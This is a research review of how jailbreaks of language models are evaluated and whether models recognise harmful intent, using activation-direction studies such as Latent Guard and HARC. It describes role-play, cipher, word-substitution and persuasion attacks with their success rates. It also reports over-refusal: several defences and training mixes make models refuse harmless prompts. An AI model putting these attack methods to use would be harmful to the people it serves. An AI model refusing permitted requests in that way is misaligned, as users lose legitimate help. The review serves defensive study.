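A fixed set of attacks can saturate quickly. In OpenAI's tests on a set of known prompt injection attacks, the share resisted rose from 64.9% for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 97.1% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 99.8% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, then fell to 96.3% for GPT-5.5. After GPT-5.2 Thinking, the set left almost no room for improvement. thezvi thought 99.8% was too high for a realistic test. OpenAI has since dropped the set because it was saturated.

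OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes both a static and an adaptive jailbreak test. The static test uses a fixed set of attacks covering biology, violence and cybersecurity, and measures the share that the model refuses. OpenAI tested the model without the classifiers and other safeguards that protect the public version, so the results reflect only the model's own resistance.

OpenAI had attacker models write these static prompts, with instructions to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so they are not simple baselines. In this respect they resemble the replayed TAP prompts in HarmBench. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* also reuses earlier search results, by testing prompts that a gradient search found on a different model. Such prompts are fixed before the test, but their success rate doesn't show what a simple rule would achieve.

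On the static set, Astra refused more often than GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol. The set still separates these models, but the comparison favours Astra because the attackers wrote the prompts to beat earlier models. Those models would probably do worse even if Astra were no more robust in general, and OpenAI acknowledges that their lower scores are expected.

Half of the static prompts came from an attacker that had not produced any of Astra's training data. This guards against Astra having simply learned one attacker's style, but the older models are still at a disadvantage.

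Astra also did better than earlier models on the adaptive test, which is stronger evidence of progress because the attackers can adjust to each model. The score depends on the budget of n attempts, since the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n, and it equals one minus the per-request ASR. OpenAI reports the score at several budgets, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

Zhu and colleagues used 28 fixed jailbreak templates, including some by expert red-teamers at the UK and US AI Safety Institutes and others from Anthropic's bug bounty, which invites outsiders to submit jailbreaks. Sets like this are probably harder for developers to prepare for than prompts from a public website. But the experiment was designed to study how well jailbroken models perform, not to rank models by robustness.

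### Rivals to search, or only a floor

One reading of these results is that simple rules rival costly attacks. A more cautious reading is that they are only a floor, so passing them does not prove robustness. The evidence for rivalry is inconsistent even on a single model:

| Success rate on Llama 2-7B | HarmBench | JailbreakRadar | Nguyen and colleagues (Qwen3 evaluator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 0.6% | 31% | 0% |
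| Fixed prompts | 0.7% (average of the templates) | 13–20% (three copied prompts) | 30% (fictional template) |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 58% | 0% |
| PAIR | 9.4% | 48% | 8% |
| GCG | 31.9% | 56% | 18% |

In HarmBench, GCG does far better than the fixed templates. In *JailbreakRadar*, the copied prompts do worse than asking directly. Nguyen and colleagues found that a fixed template beat every search. The three studies used different requests and evaluators, and response length can also affect results. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing how many tokens a model generates could shift the success rate by up to 30% when a script judged responses only by checking for refusal phrases.

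The fixed prompts also differed, which may matter just as much. Llama 2's developers trained it against several rounds of manual red-teaming, and HarmBench's templates came from the kinds of jailbreak that users had been sharing since before the model's release. The fictional template that Nguyen and colleagues used came out a few months after Llama 2, so Meta could not have trained the model on it. A fixed rule may therefore rival a search only until developers start training against it. But that can take a long time. DeepSeek-V3, a much later model, answered every question when *JailbreakRadar* used a prompt that had circulated for well over a year.

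The case for treating simple rules as a floor is stronger because it doesn't depend on the choice of evaluator. The fixed demonstrations scored zero on Llama 2 with all three evaluators that Nguyen and colleagues used, while GCG succeeded on 34%, 4% or 18% of the same requests, depending on the evaluator. In *JailbreakRadar*, none of the three copied prompts worked on Llama 3.1, but LAA succeeded on 55% of questions.

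A compute-heavy attack can also miss a weakness, as GCG did on R2D2. Withstanding one search-based attack therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust either, and a tester with a large budget should use some of it on other kinds of attack.

If fixed templates can rival stronger attacks, even on only some models, a new attack has to beat them as well as direct requests. On Llama 2, GCG scored 18%, compared with 0% for direct requests and 30% for a fixed template, so this result gives no reason to prefer the search. On Vicuna, AutoDAN scored 64% and the template 32%, with one final response each. That is better evidence that the search found something a fixed rule had missed, but it is less convincing because a second evaluator, the trained classifier, counted only two of AutoDAN's 50 Vicuna responses as successes.

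## Whether the model recognises the harmful intent: evidence from its answers

When a model refuses a direct request but answers it inside a fixed template, it may have failed to recognise the forbidden request, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. The success rate doesn't distinguish between these two faults. To fix the first, a developer would train the model to recognise disguised requests, while the second calls for training it to refuse the requests it already recognises.

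"Recognise" here means only that something in the model's output varies reliably with what the request contains. It implies nothing about awareness.

### Topic, harmfulness and purpose

The phrase "harmful intent" covers three things that a model might recognise separately: the topic of the request, the harmfulness of answering it, and the user's purpose in asking. For the chatbot that must not reveal how a novel ends, the topic is the ending and the harm lies in revealing it. The purpose might be to spoil the book for a friend or to check that it suits a child. A rewritten question can hide one of these and leave the others plain:

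| What the user sends | Topic | Harm in answering | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How does the novel end?" | Plain | Plain | Not stated |
| "How does the voyage land?" | Hidden until decoded | Hidden until decoded | Not stated |
| A member of an imagined book club asks how the novel ends | Plain | Obscured, because only a character seems to hear the answer | Appears to be storytelling |
| The user asks how it ends, to check that it suits a child | Plain | Plain, because the ban has no exceptions | Stated as harmless |
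| The user asks how it ends, to spoil it for a friend | Plain | Plain | Stated as harmful |

The chatbot should refuse all five, whatever the purpose, but many real requests are dual-use, meaning that the right response depends on who is asking and why. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on three versions of 24 such requests. The model refused 33% of them when the user gave a harmless purpose, 62% when the user gave none and 71% when the user gave a harmful one. The topic stayed the same, so the stated purpose made the difference, although the harmful purpose added only two refusals to the 15 the model gave when no purpose was stated. *Trivial Prompt Reframing Bypasses Safety Guardrails in Google's MedGemma-4B* (2026) found that, on 250 requests, two legitimate-sounding purposes raised compliance from 29% to 53% and 44%, while blunt commands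 hardly changed it.

Neither model could check whether a stated purpose was true. In a benchmark, the sender's real purpose is to run a test, so "harmful intent" in these studies usually means the purpose a reader would infer from the direct request.

### Why the topic cannot stay hidden throughout

Word substitution and encoding seem to hide all three at once, but they can't hide the topic for long if the answer is to be of any use. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reactivating Alignment*, base a defence on a similar idea, that a model's output tends to match what the user really asked for, however elaborate the prompt. For a fixed rule, the argument has four steps:

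1. A useful answer contains specific details that the original request q asked for.
2. The model never receives q. Everything it can learn about q comes from the rewritten prompt T(q).
3. T(q) must therefore contain enough information to tell q from other requests, and the model must use that information to produce the right details.
4. So by the time a useful answer exists, the model has recovered the topic.

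The third step follows from a general result in information theory. If the response R depends on q only through T(q), then

I(q; R) ≤ I(q; T(q)),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a rule turns both "How does the novel end?" and "How does the film end?" into "How does the voyage land?" and supplies no key. The two prompts are identical, so the chatbot has no basis for answering them differently and can't reliably answer both.

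When Wei and colleagues gave Claude v1.3 requests encoded in ROT13, its responses were mostly unclear and it answered almost none of the requests. This failure to decode them fits the argument.

Chen and colleagues tested their defence, SENTINEL, against an attacker with full access to the model. SENTINEL matches stretches of the prompt with stretches of the response that have a similar meaning, and keeps the words that overlap. It then uses the model's activations to judge whether those words look harmful, and stops the response if they do. The attacker optimised prompts for Vicuna-7B to make the matching pick out the wrong words. A score of 1 meant that every word of the real request ranked above the unrelated words, and 0.5 meant that the ranking was no better than chance.

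The attacker could not both hide the request and get a relevant response. The score fell to between 0.14 and 0.32 when the attacker only had to make the model begin agreeably, but the responses were often off topic or gibberish. The score was at least 0.95 when the attacker also had to keep the response on topic.

The second result follows partly from the test's design, because the target text for an on-topic response included the request's own harmful words. These attacks also left the request in ordinary language. An attack that breaks a request into fragments for the model to reassemble is closer to word substitution. Across four models, it succeeded on only 12% to 17% of requests without a defence and 2% to 5% with SENTINEL. Chen and colleagues attribute the low success rate without a defence to the models' difficulty in understanding the attack.

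The argument assumes that the model does the decoding, but sometimes the user does it. Someone who knows that a novel has 30 chapters can learn the ending by asking what happens in chapter 30. A chatbot that doesn't know how many chapters there are can't tell that chapter 30 is the ending.

A model writes its response one token at a time, so it may also begin to comply before it has identified the topic, and models seldom switch to refusing once they have begun. Because SENTINEL reads the response as well as the prompt, its success shows only that the topic is clear once an answer is under way.

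Even if the model decodes the question early, that would show only that it has identified the topic. A chatbot can decode a question without applying the operator's rule, just as a person can translate one without considering whether anyone should answer it.

SENTINEL's mistakes show that a request's topic can be a poor guide to its harmfulness. It is much easier to find sensitive words in a request than to judge whether an answer would do harm. On borderline questions that sound dangerous but are safe to answer, SENTINEL raised the refusal rate from 16% to 34% on Llama 2-7B and from 2% to 25% on Mistral-7B.

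### Asking the model to state the intent

The simplest behavioural test is to ask the model what the user wants. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024) use this question as a defence in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*. In the first turn, they ask the model to state the essential intention behind the prompt, considering safety, ethics and legality, without answering it. In the second turn, with that statement still in the conversation, they ask the model to respond to the original prompt while following its safety policy.

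Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on eight models at temperature 0. On the five that were easiest to jailbreak, it cut the average attack success rate from 72.7% to 3.8%. On SAP200, a set of disguised harmful requests, most models identified more than 90% of the hidden intentions. Without the defence, those five models gave safe responses to only about 30% of the same prompts, so they usually answered harmful requests even though they could usually identify the intent.

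The models may have recognised the harmful intent only when asked, because the question mentions safety, ethics and legality, which suggests that something may be wrong. Their answers therefore do not prove that they had recognised it earlier.

The drop in ASR is even weaker evidence of recognition. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the stated intention with a meaningless placeholder or random tokens, the defence became less effective, but the ASR stayed below 10%, so most of the benefit did not depend on a correct statement. A reminder to be safe doesn't explain the benefit either, since putting one in the system prompt left Vicuna-13B with an average ASR of 50%, compared with 1% for intention analysis. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the format of the exchange helps in itself, but they leave the reason open.

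Models did not always refuse after naming the harmful intention. Among models that named nearly all the intentions, the share of harmful final responses ranged from 0.3% for Vicuna-7B to 19.3% for MPT-30B. MPT-30B gave those responses with its own statement of the intention already in the conversation.

A role-play prompt can also make the model comply while it is being asked to state the intention. Chen and colleagues reran intention analysis on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B. When the models stated the intention in one turn and responded in the next, the attack success rate was 1% to 3% for GCG, which adds a short string to the request, but 9% to 13% for two attacks that use long role-play prompts. When the models had to do both in a single reply, the role-play attacks reached 15% to 24%. In one transcript, the model named the intention correctly, wrote the forbidden text in the same reply,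 and refused only in the next turn. Scoring only the last turn would have recorded a safe response.

A fairer test would ask a neutral question, such as what information the prompt requests, and include harmless prompts in the same frame. The tester should also record separately whether the model names the topic and whether it says answering would be harmful.

### Asking for a verdict in a separate call

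A tester can instead show the framed request to the same model in a fresh conversation and ask only whether it is harmful. This tests recognition of harm more directly, and the verdict can't influence the original answer. Zhang and colleagues included such a check as a rival defence. One of their test sets used DeepInception, the fixed fictional template that did well in the comparison by Nguyen and colleagues:

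| ASR on the fictional template | No defence | Separate harm check | Intention stated first |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 100% | 46% | 0% |
| Llama 2-7B | 72% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3-8B | 35% | 8% | 0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 90% | 53% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| MPT-30B | 100% | 42% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 94% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3% | 0% | 0% |

DeepSeek-67B complied with 94% of the framed requests, but the harm check cut that to 6%. When asked, the model apparently judged most of the prompts it had answered to be harmful, which suggests that it could recognise the harm and complied anyway. The check made no difference for Vicuna-13B, which suggests that it missed the harm. But Vicuna-13B refused every time when it had to state the intention first, so two reasonable tests of recognition give opposite results for the same model and template.

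These figures only approximate how often the check raised an alarm. A check that only filters could not increase the ASR, but on another set of prompts Llama 2's ASR rose from 1.0% to 7.5% with the check in place. Perhaps some replies to the check counted as successful jailbreaks.

Zhang and colleagues also scored this template by matching refusal phrases, so many of the replies counted as answers may have been stories with no usable content. A model that writes such a story has not clearly complied, so its reply is weak evidence of whether it recognised the harm.

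A harm check needs harmless controls, because a model that calls every strange prompt harmful will seem to recognise every forbidden request. Even a well-controlled check shows only that the model can recognise the harm when that is its only task. It might still miss the harm while also following instructions to write a scene.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a tester can check those steps for signs that the model recognised the harmful intent. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) cites work by Qin and colleagues in which models complied with harmful role-play requests even when their reasoning acknowledged a safety risk. Such an acknowledgement is better evidence of recognition than a verdict from a separate call, because it comes before the answer and without a leading question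 from the tester.

If the chatbot writes "The user wants to know the ending" in its reasoning, it has recognised the topic, and if it writes "I am not supposed to reveal this", it has also recognised the harm. "This is only a story, so I can answer" shows that it considered the harm and wrongly concluded that the fictional framing removed it.

Reasoning that never mentions a risk is harder to interpret, because a model can leave out something that affected its answer, and a developer may show users only a summary of the reasoning. A mention of risk can also mislead, because some models may have learned to add a sentence about safety whenever a subject sounds sensitive. Counting such sentences for harmless requests in the same frame would show whether a model does this.

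### When the frame itself looks like an attack

A refusal does not prove that the model recognised the harmful intent, because the form of the prompt alone can cause it. Ordinary users seldom write in ROT13 or ask for a play within a play, so a model whose safety training contains many jailbreaks may learn to refuse anything that resembles one. Claude v1.3 apparently did this with popular persona prompts.

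*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) shows how training can create this habit. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different mixtures of plain and jailbreak-style safety examples, then tested each version on 2,000 harmful and 250 harmless jailbreak-style prompts.

| Safety examples used in training | ASR on harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain, harmful and harmless | 57.5% | 1.2% |
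| Jailbreak style, harmful only | 1.0% | 54.8% |
| Jailbreak style, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Both styles, harmful only | 0.2% | 54.4% |
| Both styles, harmful and harmless | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The version with an ASR of 0.2% refused more than half of the harmless prompts, yet a tester who sent only harmful prompts would pick it as the best. Including harmless examples in the training cut those refusals to 1.6% and raised the ASR by only 1.5 percentage points. The model had been treating jailbreak style as a sign of harm, and the harmless examples largely corrected this. However, the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, so the model may not separate harmful from harmless prompts as well when the framing is unfamiliar.

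Results for word substitution are harder to interpret. In *Jailbreaking Proprietary Large Language Models using Word Substitution Cipher*, Handa, Chirmule and colleagues report that ChatGPT gave over-defensive responses to 23 of 42 harmless questions, Gemini-Pro to 13 and GPT-4 to 4. However, these counts include answers about the substitute words, which suggest that the model failed to decode the question rather than that it reacted to its form.

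Sensitive words, like an unusual form, can cause refusals. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *A Simple and Efficient Jailbreak Method Exploiting LLMs’ Helpfulness* that several models refused harmless control prompts about 20 percentage points more often than disguised harmful ones, and that intention analysis made most models refuse even more of the harmless prompts. Zhang and colleagues had looked for such side effects only on ordinary questions and knowledge tests. The losses there were mostly small, but Llama 3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 79% to 70%.

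The same uncertainty affects results for recent models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed encodings, ciphers and role-play frames had a success rate of at most 0.2%, despite roughly 50,000 attempts against each model. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 5% to 9% of the requests, depending on the model. The models may have decoded the fixed prompts and recognised the harm, or they may have refused anything that resembled a known template. To find out which, a tester would have to send harmless requests in the same encodings and frames.

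### "Missed it" or "saw it and complied"

Zhang and colleagues argue that models miss a harmful request when it is elaborately disguised, because they focus on the disguise and neglect the question inside it, and that asking for the intention corrects this. The failed harm check on Vicuna-13B fits their account, as does the mismatched generalisation described by Wei and colleagues. But a placeholder or random tokens worked nearly as well as the true intention, which should not have happened if a missed request were the whole problem.

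The evidence that a model recognises harmful intent and complies anyway is strongest when the request is in plain words. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, keeping the topic, grammatical form and type of output the same. For the chatbot, "How does the novel begin?" would be a fair counterpart to "How does the novel end?" They put both versions into the same four role-play frames and tested models from three families. Even when a frame turned a refusal into compliance, the models' activations differed between harmful and harmless requests. MPT-30B also gave harmful responses after naming the harmful intention, which supports the same conclusion.

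A model can also recognise the topic of a request but miss the harm. Suppose the chatbot recognises that a book-club scene asks about the ending, but treats the answer as harmless because a character gives it. Anyone who claims that a model "missed the intent" should therefore specify whether it missed the topic or the harm.

A tester can use matched pairs to check whether a model recognises harmful intent. Suppose the model gives useful answers to 30 framed forbidden requests. The tester then asks it, in separate calls, whether each of these prompts is harmful, and does the same for 30 harmless counterparts in the same frame.

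| Forbidden requests judged harmful | Harmless counterparts judged harmful | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 | The model can recognise the harm through the frame |
| 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 | The model reacts to the frame or the topic |
| 3 of 30 | 3 of 30 | The frame hides the harm, provided that the model judges the direct requests harmful |

The top row would make "saw it and complied" plausible, but the model might still have missed the harm while writing its answer. To check, the tester can send the prompt again with a true statement of what it asks for, and separately with a false statement of the same length and form. If the model had missed the harm, the true statement gives it the missing information and should restore many more refusals than the false one. If the model had already recognised the harm, both statements should have about the same effect.

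Zhang and colleagues' experiment with placeholders and random tokens comes close to this test. The ASR rose as the share of correct intentions fell, so missing information probably explains some of the successful jailbreaks. But the ASR stayed below 10% even with no correct intentions, so stating the true intention lowered it only slightly more than the format alone did.

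## Whether the model recognises the harmful intent: evidence from its internal states

A model's answers can't show for certain whether it recognised a forbidden request before it began to respond, because asking about the request may itself cause the model to recognise the harm. Anyone with access to the model's weights can instead examine the numbers it computes while reading the prompt, before it responds.

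### Activations and directions

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes several thousand numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's activations, or hidden states. A token's activations depend on that token and everything before it, so the activations at the end of a prompt can carry information about the whole prompt.

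A list of numbers marks a point in space, and researchers look for directions in that space that correspond to a property such as harmfulness. The usual method is to run a group of harmful requests and a group of harmless ones through the model, average each group's activations at the same layer and token position, and subtract:

v = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

If each token had only two numbers, and the harmful requests averaged (3, 1) and the harmless ones (1, 2), the direction would be the difference, (2, −1). Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point the same way, from 1 for the same direction through 0 for a right angle to −1 for opposite directions. Researchers can also test what a direction does by adding it to the activations as the model runs, which they call steering.

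*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) compared the average internal activations of many open-weight chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and used the difference to find a direction that controls refusal. Removing this direction stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The models refused most of the harmful requests used to compute the direction and answered most of the harmless ones, so the difference could reflect harm, refusal or both. Later researchers often assumed that the direction also represents harmfulness, which this comparison can't establish. If a jailbreak weakens this signal, it may have hidden the harm from the model, or it may only have prevented the refusal.

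### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how models encode harmfulness from how they encode refusal by studying cases that models get wrong, where they accept harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. They used Llama 2-7B, Llama 3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

The software around a chat model adds a few markers after the user's message to show that the model's turn comes next. Zhao and colleagues read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and again at the last of these markers. The model has already processed the whole instruction at the first of these points. But when the researchers left the markers out, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful AdvBench requests fell from 96% to 59%, and Llama 2's from 100% to 85%. This suggests that the computation leading to refusal happens partly at the markers.

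At each position, the researchers averaged the activations for correctly handled requests, then checked which average the wrongly handled ones were closer to.

| Wrongly handled request | Closer to, at the end of the instruction | Closer to, at the end of the markers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Harmful requests that the model refused | Harmless requests that it accepted |
| Harmless but refused | Harmless requests that it accepted | Harmful requests that it refused |

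The model's internal states at the end of the instruction mostly group requests by harmfulness, regardless of whether it goes on to refuse them, while those at the end of the markers group requests by whether it refuses. This pattern held on all three models, although on Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

Zhao and colleagues turn this into two scores for any prompt. For a model with L layers, the harmfulness score is

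Δ_harmful = (1/L) Σ [cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless)],

where h is the prompt's activation at the end of the instruction, each μ is a group average at the same layer and position, and the sum runs over all layers. The refusal score, Δ_refuse, has the same form but uses activations at the end of the markers and the averages for refused and accepted requests.

Suppose a chatbot with only three layers must not reveal how a novel ends, and a user has a member of an imagined book club ask about the ending. These invented similarities would give the following scores:

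| Layer | Similarity to harmful / harmless average | Difference | Similarity to refused / accepted average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 / 0.55 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.70 / 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 / 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Score | | 0.25 | | −0.20 |

The prompt resembles forbidden requests at the end of the instruction and accepted ones at the end of the markers, as one would expect if the chatbot recognised the harmful intent and complied anyway. A score of zero means that the prompt is equally close to both averages. The scores are not probabilities, and Zhao and colleagues note that the best cut-off may not be zero.

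### The reply-inversion test

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the model's average internal states for harmful and harmless instructions, taken at the end of the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between its average internal states for refused and accepted instructions, taken at the end of the markers. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions averages only about 0.1.

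Steering harmless requests along either direction can make a model refuse them. On Llama 3, refusal rates reached 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, though the harmfulness direction had much less effect on the other two models. Since both directions can lead to refusal, this experiment doesn't show that they do different things.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model was to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A model that judges the request more harmful should become more likely to answer "Certainly", while one merely pushed to refuse should become more likely to answer "No".

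| Request | Reply without steering | After steering with the harmfulness direction | After steering with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Direction added: shifts to "Certainly" | Direction added: mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Direction subtracted: shifts to "No" | Direction subtracted: mostly stays "Certainly" |

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's verdict rather than merely accompanying it. The refusal direction seems to affect the wording of the reply more directly. Subtracting it from a harmless request tended to produce "Certainly", although the request was no more harmful than before.

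The comparison is flawed because the researchers steered different tokens in the two conditions, as an appendix explains. They applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the added question, but applied the refusal direction to every token, including the markers, because it had almost no effect on Qwen2 otherwise. The restricted run on Qwen2 partly addresses this, since the harmfulness direction changed the verdict while the refusal direction, applied to the same tokens, did almost nothing. But the refusal direction was computed at the markers and may not work at positions where the model doesn't normally use it.

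The harmfulness direction also varies with the category of harm. On Qwen2, the researchers subtracted different harmfulness directions from requests involving hate, harassment or violence. The direction computed from the same category changed the verdict to "No" every time, the one for political campaigning did so 32% of the time, and the average over all categories 52%. Refusal directions were much more similar across categories. A tester who computes a harmfulness direction from requests about fraud could therefore wrongly conclude that a model didn't recognise the harm in a request about violence.

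### What jailbreaks do to the two signals

Zhao and colleagues computed both scores for successful jailbreaks that used persuasive rewordings, handwritten templates, or suffixes found by GCG. With suffixes and templates, the refusal score generally fell below zero while the harmfulness score often stayed positive. Some persuasive rewordings pushed the harmfulness score below zero too.

They also built a detector, Latent Guard, that flags a prompt as harmful when its harmfulness score is above zero. Its accuracy on jailbreaks is therefore also the share of jailbreak prompts that the model still represented as harmful by this measure. The group averages came from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. For comparison, the table gives results for Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe.

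| Correctly classified: Latent Guard / Llama Guard 3 | Llama 2-7B | Llama 3-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak with added suffix | 100% / 100% | 91.0% / 99.2% | 100% / 97.8% |
| Jailbreak by persuasive rewording | 41.6% / 0% | 65.0% / 6.8% | 75.0% / 17.8% |
| Jailbreak with handwritten template | 100% / 76.0% | 100% / 50.0% | 53.5% / 91.4% |
| Direct harmful request, accepted | 93.9% / 45.5% | 59.3% / 37.3% | 54.6% / 59.4% |
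| Harmless request, refused | 100% / 84.4% | 78.5% / 50.0% | 91.6% / 50.0% |

Handwritten templates are the closest of these to a rule-based baseline. On the two Llama models, every successful template prompt still looked harmful in the model's internal states, so the models seem to have recognised the harm and complied anyway. On Qwen2, almost half of the successful template prompts looked harmless, and Llama Guard 3 was far better at recognising the harm. The same kind of rule may therefore succeed for different reasons on different models.

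A low harmfulness score is harder to interpret for persuasive rewording, because the rewording may have made the request itself less harmful, in which case the low score would be correct.

The template results also lack a control with harmless requests in the same templates, so a model that reacts to the templates themselves would score 100% too. The refused harmless requests in the last row are ordinary questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process, so they can't serve as this control. In the book-club example, the control would be "How does the novel begin?" in the same frame. If that prompt scored 0.22, the 0.25 for the ending would mostly reflect the frame. If it scored −0.15, the frame alone could not explain the difference.

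Two details of the set-up may also make the model appear to recognise harm and still comply more often than it does. In the paper's template example, the forbidden request comes last and in plain words, where the researchers read the harmfulness score. A rule that puts the request elsewhere might give a different result. The researchers also identified refusals by matching set phrases, so some of the requests counted as "accepted" may have received no useful answer.

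Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar data. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version detected between 20% and 51% of harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding about 50 harmful examples from the category under test raised this to between 83% and 95%, but those figures cover only harmful texts, so they don't measure whether false alarms also rose. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the Llama 2 version caught 73% of the unsafe messages but passed only 35% of the safe ones. A harmfulness score above zero is therefore hard to interpret until the tester has checked the cut-off on harmless prompts of the same kind.

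### Recognition while the model is answering

Even if a model's internal states don't reflect the harm in a prompt, they may do so once the harmful text starts to appear. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, looked for this in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Besides the two directions at the end of the prompt, they computed two more from the first 32 tokens of the response. The response-side harmfulness direction is the average for harmful responses minus the average for harmless ones, and the response-side refusal direction is the average for refusals minus the average for harmful responses.

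They then measured successful jailbreaks of three kinds: DAN (a family of persona prompts), PAIR, and CodeAttack, which hides a request in computer code. On Llama 3.1-8B, in a late layer, the results were as follows:

| Prompt | Harmfulness at the end of the instruction | Refusal at the end of the markers | Signals during the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | High | High | High |
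| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below zero | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Weaker, but distinct from harmless |
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |

The DAN result agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found for templates on Llama. The PAIR result doesn't fit the paper's general claim that successful jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction before the response begins, because PAIR's refusal signal is high and the model still complies. The two accounts of PAIR on Qwen2.5 also conflict, since one reports a moderate to high harmfulness signal at the prompt and the other reports a negative signal.

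Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it generates it, even when it missed the harm in the prompt. But activations during a response reflect the text the model has just written, so a direction built from harmful and harmless responses may simply detect that text. This is recognition in a limited sense, and it doesn't show that the model had understood the request before it began to answer. The response-side refusal signal is even less certain on Qwen2.5, where the refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.69 with the harmfulness direction in a late layer, so harmful text would raise both signals there.

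HARC itself is a training method that tries to make the two signals rise together. For a harmful prompt, it adds the penalty

max(0, 0.5 − p_harm) + max(0, 0.5 − p_ref),

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the prompt's activations and the harmfulness and refusal directions. If p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4 = 0.4, and training pushes the refusal signal up. For a harmless prompt, the penalty is the sum of whatever positive values the two signals have. The method applies the same penalties during the response, trains the model on examples of refusal, and keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original ones.

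The paper's "attack success rate" is an average judge rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the responses got the top rating of 5 and the rest got a 1, or that every response got a 2.

| Result (lower is better) | Llama 3.1-8B: original | Refusal examples only | HARC | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Refusal examples only | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.470 | 0.047 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.157 | 0.140 |
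| Persuasive rewording (PAP) | 0.655 | 0.037 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| Fixed fictional template (DeepInception) | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| CodeAttack | 0.350 | 0.455 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.505 | 0.340 |
| Refusals of harmless questions | 10.9% | 23.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 33.9% | 2.6% |

HARC cut the score for the fictional template almost to zero while refusing fewer harmless questions than the original model. Training on refusal examples alone also worked fairly well against the template, but it more than doubled refusals of harmless questions.

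A fairer comparison is between HARC and a version with refusal examples and the term that preserves ordinary answers, because the two differ only in the penalties on the two directions. Averaged over PAIR, persuasion and CodeAttack, that version scored 0.233 on Llama and 0.400 on Qwen, against 0.120 and 0.173 for HARC, so the penalties do seem to help. But applying them only at the prompt gave 0.120 and 0.147, so adding them during the response did not improve average robustness. It did reduce refusals of harmless questions, from 3.9% to 3.5% on Llama (about one question) and from 5.7% to 2.6% on Qwen. These results are better evidence for strengthening both signals than for the idea that recognition during the response is what stops a jailbreak.

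CodeAttack remained the hardest attack to stop, and after training the model's internal states for its prompts were still close to those for harmless prompts. Chua and colleagues explain that the method can only strengthen a signal that is already present. If their explanation is right, coupling the two directions would help when a model recognises a request as harmful but answers it anyway, and would do little when the model fails to recognise the harm.

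### Substituted words

Neither Chua and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues directly tested word-substitution or encoding rules, though Chua and colleagues tested CodeAttack, which is the closest to them. The most relevant evidence comes from the opposite kind of experiment, in which *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content and kept the sentence structure, much as one might change "How does the novel end?" to "How does the river end?"

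The researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers that take activations as input, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones on three models. The probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out requests from the same datasets. On harmful requests that had been rewritten to be harmless, accuracy fell to between 8% and 37%, because the probes still labelled most of them harmful. When the researchers also changed the phrasing, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had relied heavily on how harmful requests in these datasets are usually phrased. They also labelled 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words as harmful.

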